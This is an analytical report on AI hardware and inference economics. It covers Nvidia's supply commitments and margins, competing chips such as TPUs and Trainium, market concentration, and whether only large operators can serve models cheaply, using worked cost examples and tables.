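Nvidia spent about $29 billion to produce what it sold in its latest quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production. If revenue grows 75% in fiscal 2028, as Nvidia expects, production will cost roughly $200 billion that year, and the commitments would cover about two years at that level. They look reasonable if Nvidia's forecast is right, but very large if growth stops.

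A fall in demand would then hurt Nvidia's margin in a way it would not if the company bought parts only as needed. Suppose Nvidia has committed to buy $100 billion of parts, enough for chips that would sell for $400 billion at a 75% margin, and customers want only half as many chips at that price.

| What Nvidia does | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only the parts it needs | $200 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | 75% |
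| Pays for all the parts and uses half | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| Pays for all the parts and cuts prices to sell every chip | $238 billion | $100 billion | $138 billion | 58% |

Only a company without commitments can choose the first row. The last row uses the elasticity of 1.33 from the previous section. At that elasticity, Nvidia would have to cut its prices by about 41% to sell every chip. Doing so would still be better than leaving half of the parts unused. The same commitments that make chips hard for rivals to build in a shortage would therefore push Nvidia towards large price cuts in a glut. Token sellers would gain from those cuts, and rival chipmakers would have to match them.

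The example is harsher than reality in some ways. Nvidia might persuade suppliers to accept delays, and it can use reserved factory capacity for a later chip more easily than finished parts for an old one. But Nvidia has also made commitments to its customers. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and GfxSpeak warns that these commitments expose Nvidia to customers who cannot pay. If demand for AI fell, those customers could struggle to pay at the same time as Nvidia's unused parts piled up. Tom's Hardware reports that before he left, Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the buying strategy was sustainable.

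### Who gets the chips in a shortage

While chips are scarce, Nvidia has to decide who receives them. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that the company favours neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to keep a few hyperscalers from controlling the market. Huang denied this. He said that Nvidia works out forecasts with its customers, but that customers join the queue only when they send a purchase order. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", he said, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. He also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers need to rely on the price it quotes.

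The available figures do not show whether Nvidia favours neoclouds. Its sales outside the hyperscalers have grown much faster than its sales to them, which could mean that Nvidia favoured neoclouds or that neoclouds ordered earlier and built faster. According to secwatch.observer, early Vera Rubin systems went to Google, Microsoft and Oracle as well as to CoreWeave and Nebius. Proving favouritism would require the dates when systems were ordered and delivered and when each data centre was ready.

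The rule could also favour neoclouds even if Nvidia follows it. Kress's description in November added financing to the conditions a customer must meet. Nvidia has invested in several neoclouds and guaranteed some of their obligations, and Huang said in the same interview that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. With such help, a neocloud that could not otherwise afford an order can place one and wait its turn.

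A place in the queue is valuable because Nvidia charges less than the most desperate buyers would pay. This gives customers a reason to order early and in large quantities, which ties up money they might have spent on other chips. But a developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips this year may decide to pay for the move to a rival's. It would then have an alternative when negotiating with Nvidia, even after the shortage ends.

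## The rival chips and who runs on them

The largest AI developers already use chips from several companies, and most are also buying more Nvidia chips. They usually announce orders in gigawatts, which measure the electrical power of the data centres that will hold the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and fill with Nvidia systems.

| Chip | Main known use | Largest known order or plan |
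|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Training and inference at Google, mostly training at Anthropic | Anthropic, about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | Much of Anthropic's inference, some training | Anthropic, up to 5 gigawatts |
| AMD Instinct | General-purpose, with OpenAI and Anthropic as customers | OpenAI, 6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Inference at OpenAI | OpenAI, 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
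| Cerebras | Very fast inference at OpenAI | OpenAI, 0.75 gigawatts |
| Huawei Ascend | Inference at DeepSeek | No public figure |

### Google's TPU

Google built the TPU around a systolic array, a large grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip fetches each number from memory less often. A GPU uses more of its area for circuits that schedule many different kinds of work. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that AI is mostly predictable matrix multiplication, which would make that flexibility wasteful. Huang replied that researchers keep inventing new kinds of model and need a chip they can program for any of them.

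The eighth generation of TPUs has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). According to *GPU帝国松动* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Google can link 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one system. In a group of 1,024 TPU 8i chips, data crosses at most seven links to reach any other chip, compared with 16 in the older layout. Shorter routes matter for inference because the chips exchange results many times for every token.

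Google trains and runs Gemini on TPUs. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, but Dylan Patel told Sequoia that Anthropic uses TPUs mostly for training.

Anthropic's TPU orders are very large. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services by July 2033. The three sums total $408 billion to $433 billion, but some of the cloud spending may not be for TPUs, since Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia's chips.

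For years, customers who wanted TPUs had to rent them, almost always from Google's own cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google had begun selling them as hardware. Meta is one large buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle plans to offer TPUs from 2027, which would make it the first major rival cloud to do so. Google now competes with Nvidia for some customers, although it keeps most of its TPUs for itself.

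### Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct

Anthropic runs much of its inference on Trainium, despite the chip's name. Inter Capital describes an agreement for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Sean reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Dylan Patel says Trainium's rental price depended partly on how well the chip worked. If it did badly, the price would fall and the customer could eventually cancel, so Amazon carried part of the risk of an unproven chip. OpenAI also rents Trainium.

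AMD's Instinct chips are GPUs, so they are the closest substitute for Nvidia's in design, and any cloud company can buy them. OpenAI has committed to 6 gigawatts of them, with the first due in the second half of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses them too. AMD's data-centre revenue, which also includes sales of ordinary server processors, more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, but Nvidia's is 16 times as much.

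### Chips for fast answers

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom to run its own models. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on Google's TPU, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2029. The first chips should enter data centres around the end of 2026, so Jalapeño's performance in a large service is still unproven.

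Cerebras makes one giant processor from a whole silicon wafer, while other companies cut the wafer into many chips. The processor has 44 gigabytes of memory on it and can read that memory at 21 million gigabytes a second, compared with 64,000 gigabytes a second for the eight-chip B200 server described earlier. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems for answers that must arrive quickly.

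The drawback is that the memory holds little data. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes as four-bit numbers. Storing them would take 32 Cerebras wafers, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Dylan Patel sees this as Cerebras's main risk, because customers mostly want fast answers from the best models, which may grow beyond ten trillion parameters.

Nvidia has responded with a new system based on technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips also rely on fast memory inside the processor. Each Groq chip in the system has only half a gigabyte of this memory. A rack of 256 chips has 128 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need 11 racks. Nvidia therefore pairs the Groq racks with Rubin GPUs, which have room for large models and long prompts, and uses the Groq chips to generate tokens faster.

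Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the market for faster, more expensive tokens had only recently appeared. When tokens were almost free, the best system was the one that produced the most of them. Now some customers, such as software engineers, earn enough from faster answers to pay much more per token, so a system that produces fewer tokens can still make more money.

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. News reports often call this an acquisition, which it legally was not. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff joined Nvidia, while Groq remained a separate company and kept its cloud service. 虎嗅网 puts the price at $20 billion for the technology and the team. Groq can still offer the technology to others because the licence is non-exclusive, but it is probably a much weaker competitor without the people who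 developed it.

### Huawei's Ascend at DeepSeek

Huawei's Ascend chips matter mostly in China, where American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best products. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). This is better evidence than a benchmark because real users depend on the service, but it is evidence only for inference, not training.

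It is less clear whether Ascend could take customers from Nvidia outside China. Dwarkesh Patel argued that export controls would keep Chinese factories several generations behind, so an exported Huawei chip would have to compete with much more advanced ones. Huang replied that chip design, networking and software matter more than the manufacturing process. He estimated that better transistors added only about 75% to performance between Hopper and Blackwell, a small part of the total gain.

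### How much worse can a rival chip be?

A chip's price depends on its cost and the seller's gross margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $120. If a rival's chip also cost $30 to make and sold at that price, a customer could buy four for the price of one from Nvidia. On chip price alone, the rival's chip would match Nvidia's performance per dollar with a quarter of the performance.

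Four slow chips also need four times as much power, cooling and space as one fast chip. In the earlier cost breakdown, servers made up 60% of a data centre's yearly cost and everything else made up 40%. If the whole 60% went to Nvidia at a 75% margin, selling the same chips at cost would cut the server portion from 60 to 15 and the total from 100 to 55. A rival that sold at cost would then need at least 55% of Nvidia's performance to match its total cost for the same amount of computing.

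Custom chip suppliers don't sell at cost, though. As mentioned earlier, Huang objected that they earn a 65% margin, not far below the 70% he accepted for Nvidia. The table shows how much the supplier's margin changes the result, assuming that the two chips cost the same to make and use the same power.

| Nvidia's margin | Rival's margin | Performance needed, chip price alone | Performance needed, all data-centre costs |
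|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 25% | 55% |
| 75% | 65% | 71% | 83% |
| 70% | None | 30% | 58% |
| 70% | 65% | 86% | 91% |

With Huang's figures, the custom chip is only 14% cheaper than Nvidia's, which saves about 9% of the total cost. The custom chip must therefore be almost as good as Nvidia's to be worth using. Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that it could be up to 70% worse holds only if the rival chipmaker earns nothing and power and buildings are free.

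However, the result depends heavily on the margins. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia's margin at 75%, about 20 points above its closest competitor's. A rival with a 55% margin would need 73% of Nvidia's performance.

Supporting a second kind of chip also takes engineers, whose cost does not depend on the number of chips. If a developer needed 500 extra engineers at $1 million a year each, they would add about 6% to the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. That would raise the performance needed from 83% to 89% in the second row of the table, and from 91% to 97% in the last. Spread over ten gigawatts, the same team would add only about 0.6 percentage points.

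The TPU's advantage in SemiAnalysis's eight-bit test was also modest: its tokens cost 18% less than the B200's.

### What a gigawatt costs to rent

Rental prices are another way to compare chips because they already include the cost of the building and, usually, the power. Dylan Patel gave Sequoia several prices, which appear to be yearly.

| Chips | Billion dollars per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
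| Trainium, rented by Anthropic and OpenAI | Under 10 |
| Nvidia GPUs before the 2026 shortage | 12 to 13 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, Anthropic's deal in Norway | About 12.5 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, recent neocloud deals | About 16 |
| Nvidia GPUs, rented by Google from SpaceX | About 25 |

The neocloud figure comes from 22V Research (2026), which cites deals by Nscale and Lambda. The Norwegian figure follows from a six-year, $10 billion contract for 133 megawatts, described by Forkast. These prices are only roughly comparable, because some contracts may count the whole site's power and others only the computers' power.

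The building accounts for little of the difference. 22V Research estimates that a building with power but no computers rents for about $2 billion per gigawatt a year. Dylan Patel's figures for similar space, $120 to $160 per kilowatt a month, come to between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion. Most of the rent for computing capacity therefore pays for the computers and the cloud company's profit.

At $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with $12.5 billion for Nvidia's GPUs, Trainium has the same cost per token if it produces 80% as many tokens per gigawatt. Dylan Patel said that Amazon would probably charge more for Trainium now, so comparing its old price with Nvidia's current one would exaggerate the saving.

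When a developer can't get more power, a rival chip that matches Nvidia's cost per token can still earn it less profit. Suppose one gigawatt of Nvidia's chips costs $12.5 billion and produces tokens worth $25 billion, while one gigawatt of Trainium costs $10 billion and produces 80% as many tokens, worth $20 billion. Each token costs the same, but the profit is $12.5 billion with Nvidia and $10 billion with Trainium. Trainium would need to produce 90% as many tokens to match Nvidia's profit. A power shortage therefore favours the chip that produces the most tokens per watt, and developers with high margins lose the most by choosing a less efficient one.

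### Was the growth "100% Anthropic"?

In April, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Anthropic had just ordered several gigawatts of TPUs if Nvidia's chips produced the cheapest tokens. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said the growth of both TPUs and Trainium was "100% Anthropic". He attributed Anthropic's choice to Google's and Amazon's early investments in the company.

The claim was never literally true, because Google runs Gemini on TPUs and Gemini has grown too. Huang presumably meant outside customers, but even that did not hold for long. Dylan Patel named OpenAI as a Trainium customer soon afterwards, and Meta installed TPUs in its own data centres. By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026).

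Anthropic is still by far the largest known outside buyer. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that Broadcom expects $56 billion in custom AI chip sales that year, to customers including Google and Meta. If the two figures are comparable, Anthropic would account for a little over a third of those sales.

OpenAI would be the most important counterexample. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, citing one unnamed person and giving no financial terms. Parekh adds that OpenAI advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its best models to TPUs, for training and inference. The job ad suggests the plan is serious, but in 2025 OpenAI rented TPUs from Google's cloud, then signed a new deal with Nvidia and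 said it had no plans to use TPUs.

There is also a technical reason for doubt. Dylan Patel said TPUs might be a terrible choice for OpenAI, because its models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do and have other features that suit Nvidia's chips better. If OpenAI buys TPUs anyway, it may be designing different models or need chips badly enough to accept a poor fit.

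Huang also said that OpenAI was "vastly Nvidia". In August he put its existing and planned Nvidia systems at about 12 gigawatts by 2030, possibly 16. OpenAI's plans for AMD, Cerebras and its own chip add up to 16.75 gigawatts. If all these plans go ahead, Nvidia would supply between 42% and 49% of the total. But Nvidia's figure includes systems that already work, while most of the other systems do not exist yet.

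Anthropic is now buying many more chips from Nvidia as well as from its rivals. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, all of it on Nvidia GPUs. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing to peak in 2027, and the share from Broadcom's custom chips to rise to more than 70% by the end of the decade.

### Two estimates of Nvidia's market share

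Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, according to one 虎嗅网 article, and 74% of the market for inference chips, according to another. Neither article gives a source or a definition for its figure. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's position in inference has strengthened.

The two shares are hard to combine. Activant Capital estimated that inference uses about two thirds of AI computing. If Nvidia had 74% of that and every chip used for training, its overall share would be:

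(2/3 × 74%) + (1/3 × 100%) = 83%

Nvidia could not reach 90%, and its share of training is well below 100% because Google and Anthropic train on TPUs. The two estimates probably count different things.

Sales data suggest the difference might arise because a figure near 90% leaves out many of the custom chips. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion is 94% of the total for Nvidia and AMD. Adding a quarter of Broadcom's expected $56 billion lowers Nvidia's share to 84%. The calculation is rough, because the companies' reporting periods differ, Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, and Amazon's chips may be missing.

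Nvidia's share of revenue also overstates its share of the world's computing, because its margins are higher than its rivals'. If gross margins are 75% for Nvidia, 65% for Broadcom and 55% for AMD, Nvidia's share of the same sales falls from 84% to 77% when measured by what the products cost to make. Cutting prices would lower Nvidia's share of revenue even if it sold just as many chips.

The market is highly concentrated under both published estimates of Nvidia's share, 90% and 74%. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared market share, exceeds 1,800. Nvidia's share alone contributes 8,100 under the higher estimate and 5,476 under the lower. But some customers depend on Nvidia more than others. Anthropic has working alternatives for both training and inference, while a small company that hosts DeepSeek's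 models may have none.

### From one supplier to another

A developer that moves to TPUs stops paying Nvidia's margin, but it then depends on Google, which sells a competing model. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Nvidia has great power over its customers' costs, but it has less reason than Google to want a frontier developer to fail.

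Long contracts make the new dependence harder to escape. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Its minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year over the contracts' terms. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $39 billion. Anthropic can still give new business to other suppliers as it grows, but it can't easily threaten to withdraw spending it has already promised.

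Anthropic has tried to limit each supplier's power over it. It spent years building software that assigns each task to whichever Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD chips suit it best. It is also leasing its own data centres from partners that supply the land and power. TPUs leased through Broadcom can run outside Google's cloud, which reduces Google's control over the service. These TPUs still depend on Google's design and, like Nvidia's chips, on TSMC and the memory makers.

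Even Google still uses Nvidia GPUs. It was willing to pay SpaceX about twice the usual rent for them during the shortage, and some of its projects outside Gemini run mainly on GPUs. Dylan Patel thinks developers will keep some general-purpose chips because they don't know what kind of model they will be training in a year, and a specialised chip that suits today's models may not suit the next ones.

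Switching to a hyperscaler's chip therefore mainly changes whom a developer depends on. Using both it and Nvidia's chips can reduce that dependence, because each supplier must compete for the developer's next order. This works only if the developer can move a large share of its models between the chips and the other supplier has spare capacity. In late 2026, capacity was scarce everywhere.

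## Whether only large operators can serve models cheaply

Only a large developer can afford separate teams of engineers for several kinds of chip. A large operator may also benefit from having more requests to fill its batches, a steadier flow of them, and better terms when it buys equipment and power or borrows money. If these advantages kept growing with size, a few companies would eventually produce nearly all tokens, including those from open-weight models that anyone may host.

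Economists use the term minimum efficient scale for the smallest output at which the cost per unit stops falling. If that scale is small compared with total demand, the market has room for many sellers.

### Filling a batch

A busy chip produces much cheaper tokens than a lightly used one, because batching lets it process many requests together. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the difference on one H100 that cost $6.98 an hour. The chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

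| Requests per second | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.31 |

The cost fell 20-fold between 1 and 25 requests a second, then barely changed. The chip could complete only about 24 requests a second, so any beyond that had to wait. At 100 requests a second, the typical user waited 2.6 seconds for the first token. Meeting one response-time target meant limiting the load, which raised the lowest possible cost from 31 to 37 cents. For a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, the lowest possible cost nearly doubled.

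Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why the cost levels off. In the simplest case, a larger batch makes tokens cheaper until its arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, which happens at this batch size:

batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory speed)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second. With two bytes per parameter, the best batch size is about 300 requests for a model of any size. Beyond that, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token, so the operator should start a second copy of the model, which produces tokens at the same cost as the first.

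### Spreading one model over many chips

Larger models need more chips per copy. Erdil's full calculation includes the time chips spend exchanging data. By this calculation, serving a copy efficiently at the speeds customers seemed to prefer takes 7 H100s for Llama 3 70B, 54 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 100 for GPT-4, whose design Erdil had to assume.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) supports the idea that these gains run out. The team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. Spreading the model's experts over 72 chips for decode gave 5.2 times as many tokens per chip as using groups of 16. DeepSeek used groups of 144 chips, yet the team's output per chip was only 6.6% lower than DeepSeek's in a test that simulated multi-token prediction.

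Renting 96 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would cost $2.3 million a year. That is expensive for a company that only wants to try a model, but not for one whose business is selling tokens. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips, so an operator can rent a group of about this size as a single product. SemiAnalysis reports that Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks spread models over many chips, as the frontier developers do.

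### Spare capacity for busy moments

Demand varies, so an operator needs more capacity than its average load requires. Suppose requests arrive independently at random and, on average, 100 are in progress at once. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the load varies, is the square root of the average, or 10. An operator that keeps a reserve of three standard deviations needs capacity for 130 requests. It rarely runs out, but on average it uses only 77% of the capacity it pays for.

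share of capacity used = average load ÷ (average load + 3 × √average load)

| Average load | Standard deviation | Capacity needed | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 130 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,095 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,300 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,003,000 | 99.7% |

Growing from 100 requests to 10,000 cuts the capacity needed per request by 21%. Growing another hundredfold cuts it by less than 3%.

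The example assumes that requests are independent. In practice, customers in the same country work at the same hours, so adding more of them doesn't use the capacity that sits idle at night. Some customers also send many requests at once. If a load of 10,000 requests comes in bursts of 100 that start and finish together, the operator uses only 77% of its capacity, the same as an operator with 100 independent requests. A host that depends on a few large customers therefore gains less from its size than the table suggests.

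Small hosts can also share demand without merging. A host with more requests than it can handle can pass some to another, and a host with idle chips can sell tokens through a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

Requests for unrelated models can't share a batch, so the load on each model matters more than the host's total. A company with 200 rarely used models may fill its batches less fully than a smaller company with one popular model. Models adapted from the same base can be an exception. Activant Capital reports that 95% of Fireworks' tokens come from models that customers have trained further on their own data. Fireworks can run many of these variants on one shared base model, so their requests share most of the work.

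### DeepSeek's service in 2025

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its service in early 2025. The models and chips are now old, but the figures show how large an efficient service had to be. DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the figures. It used an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day, or 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

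According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), one copy of the system took 22 servers, 4 for prefill and 18 for decode, so DeepSeek was running about ten copies. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so roughly 90,000 answers were in progress at any time. By the formula above, the reserve for random variation would be only 1%. DeepSeek had almost nothing left to gain from fuller batches or more pooling, even though all its chips would rent for only about $44 million a year at October's H100 price.

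The daily cycle in demand mattered more. DeepSeek needed 278 servers at the busiest time, 23% more than the average. When demand fell at night, it moved servers to research and training, so its cost figure excludes them for those hours. A host with no other use for those servers would have paid for all 278 all day, at a cost 23% higher. Companies that also train models, or rent chips to others that do, therefore have an advantage over companies that only sell tokens.

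DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 that day if every token had sold at the price of its R1 model, for a gross margin of 84%. Its actual revenue was much lower because its V3 model cost less, many people used the service free, and customers got a discount at night.

### Engineers and free software

A program that makes inference 10% cheaper is worth more to a company that sells more tokens. Activant Capital's interviewees put the gap between the best private software and free alternatives at about 10% for unmodified models, and said it was wider for modified ones.

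Suppose a host hires 20 specialists, about as many as Together AI has on its kernel engineering team, at $1 million a year each to get that 10%. It breaks even only if it spends at least $200 million a year on computing. A smaller host is better off using the free programs and accepting costs about 10% higher than they could be.

The free programs also keep up with new models. According to LMSYS (2026), SGLang could run DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release, so a small host did not have to write its own software first. The developers of SGLang and its main free competitor, vLLM, each claim that their program runs on about 400,000 chips.

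Even large companies don't always have the best software. In March 2026 Microsoft added Fireworks' platform to its own cloud, although it could have afforded a bigger engineering team than Fireworks has. AI may soon make such engineering teams less important. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that kernels written by AI agents ran a small model 28% faster than the company's handwritten ones. If every host gets tools like these, large operators will lose much of their engineering advantage.

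### Chips, power and the price of money

Some advantages of scale continue well beyond the size of DeepSeek's 2025 service, but a discount on Nvidia's chips does not seem to be one of them. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that Nvidia charges neoclouds and hyperscalers the same price, and Nvidia says the same.

Owning chips makes a bigger difference to an operator's costs than buying them in bulk. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning a GB200 chip costs $1.84 an hour, while the closely related B200 rented for $9.52 an hour at the end of November. But an owner that uses a chip itself gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. The gap is therefore mainly a gain from having bought chips before the shortage, and a small company that bought early would get it too.

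Many hosts did not buy early. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups that had only leased capacity were struggling to find enough, and some had begun to buy chips. Leasing also takes a lot of cash. Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*, a summary of an interview, says that new GB200 capacity requires a contract of three to five years, with 20 to 30% paid in advance. A host that wants $100 million of capacity would have to pay $20 million to $30 million before earning any revenue from it.

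Large companies can also arrange their own power. Wing VC reports that hyperscalers have signed contracts for about 10 gigawatts of nuclear power, some lasting into the 2040s. The benefit is mainly a secure supply rather than a lower price, because electricity is about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost and a 20% discount would save about 1.4% of that cost.

Google gets a larger saving from making fuller use of its power supply, which a host that rents a few racks can't do. The computers in a data centre typically draw only 60 to 70% of the power they could. Patel said that Google installs about 1.5 gigawatts of hardware on a one-gigawatt site and moves work around to stay within the limit. The building, cooling and power equipment make up about 21% of the yearly cost, so spreading them over 50% more hardware would save about 7% of the total cost per chip.

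Only the largest operators can justify designing their own chips. Tokens were 18% cheaper on Google's TPU than on Nvidia's B200 in a favourable test, and hosts that buy TPUs may be able to share in the saving.

### Why neoclouds can be better and still pay more

CoreWeave is much smaller than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, yet Patel said its GPU service was "objectively better" than theirs in SemiAnalysis's tests of performance and reliability. He gave no figures, so the size of the lead is unclear. The lead is partly due to the hyperscalers' custom networking equipment, though Amazon has narrowed the gap with several new versions of its equipment. Patel also said that when Microsoft doubled its plans, its construction teams could not keep up and it had to rent from neoclouds.

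Neoclouds pay more for capital than hyperscalers because lending to them is riskier. A hyperscaler can buy chips with profits from its other businesses, or borrow against the whole company. A neocloud typically sells its capacity about six months before the capacity is ready, then borrows against the customer's contract to buy the chips. If the customer fails, the lender is left with chips that may have lost much of their value because newer ones produce tokens more cheaply.

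Suppose a hyperscaler borrows at 5% and a neocloud at 10%, and both repay the cost of their equipment over five years. For every $100 of equipment, the hyperscaler pays $23.10 a year and the neocloud $26.40, or 14% more. Servers and networking make up about 68% of a data centre's yearly cost, so the neocloud's total cost is about 10% higher. To match the hyperscaler's cost per token, the neocloud would need to produce about 10% more tokens from the same hardware.

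Data-centre landlords also charge riskier tenants more. Patel had seen a tenant with weak credit pay $200 per kilowatt a month, compared with $140 in the middle of the usual range. For a gigawatt, the difference adds $0.7 billion a year, or about 8% of the total cost.

A neocloud that must sell capacity before building it also can't wait for a better price. SpaceX could afford to build first and sell capacity that was already running, which helped it charge Google about twice the usual rent. But even hyperscalers have limited cash. According to Wing VC, Google's parent company, Alphabet, recently spent more cash in a quarter than it took in, for the first time in its history.

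### The finances of independent hosts

In 2025, many people expected the large clouds to easily outcompete the independent hosts. Mandaro and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that these hosts often had to rent chips from the same clouds they competed with, which had reduced gross margins at some of them.

The best-known hosts have grown quickly. Activant Capital reports that Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. BTW Media reports that Together AI raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion and planned to expand its infrastructure about 50-fold. Newcomer reports that Baseten was seeking a valuation of $11 billion and Fireworks was in talks at $15 billion. Investors expect these companies to survive, but they formed that view during a shortage, when almost anyone with working chips could sell tokens.

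Margins are better evidence of whether the hosts can compete. Sacra, a research firm, estimates Together AI's gross margin at about 45%. That figure covers the whole company, which gets only 30 to 40% of its revenue from selling tokens and most of the rest from renting out chips. Erdil's comparison with 2024 prices suggests a similar gross margin on tokens, below 50%, because hosts charged less than twice what their chips cost to rent. gu-log's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a blog summary of SemiAnalysis's research, estimates that hosts should be able to earn a margin of about 60%.

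These independent companies are still large. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, more than 30 times DeepSeek's total on the day DeepSeek described. Their success shows that a company can compete without being a hyperscaler, but it is weaker evidence that hosts with only a few hundred chips can.

Smaller hosts compete in "a very crowded market", Palazzolo writes in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*. Prime Intellect, valued at $1 billion in July, was buying the start-up to improve its technology. Patel expects many neoclouds to fail and says many of CoreWeave's early competitors already have. Data-centre builders often fail because they can't finish construction on time, which has little to do with the cost of serving a token. According to the interview summary, Baseten's chief executive counted "probably 12 good clouds", of which three or four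 were excellent.

### Room for many hosts

Patel expected the world to add about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2026. At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, they would cost about $170 billion a year to own and run. If two thirds of that went to inference, and an efficient service now cost ten times the $44 million a year that DeepSeek's would, the new capacity alone would be enough for more than 250 such services.

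Far fewer hosts will exist, because each also needs customers, reliable data centres and lenders. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in serving models, and Korinek and Vipra's argument for such a monopoly is much weaker for inference alone.

The largest operators still have lower costs. Cheaper loans, better use of power and in-house chips may each save 5 to 20%, and in a glut large operators could use those savings to cut prices. If a host with a 45% gross margin had to match a 20% price cut, its margin would fall to about 31%. It could survive if its other expenses were low, but a host that had borrowed heavily to buy chips might not. The most likely result is perhaps a dozen or more large hosts of open-weight models, with low profits for those without cheap capital or their own software. For closed models, only the developer and the clouds it chooses may sell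 access, however cheaply another company could run them.

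## How inference income pays for training, and how many developers it supports

A company that hosts someone else's model only has to cover the cost of running it. A frontier developer also has to pay for training, which it hopes to do with income from inference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went through the arithmetic in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*.

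In what he called a toy model, a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing runs inference, which supports $150 billion of sales, and the other half is used for training. The developer makes a profit of $50 billion.

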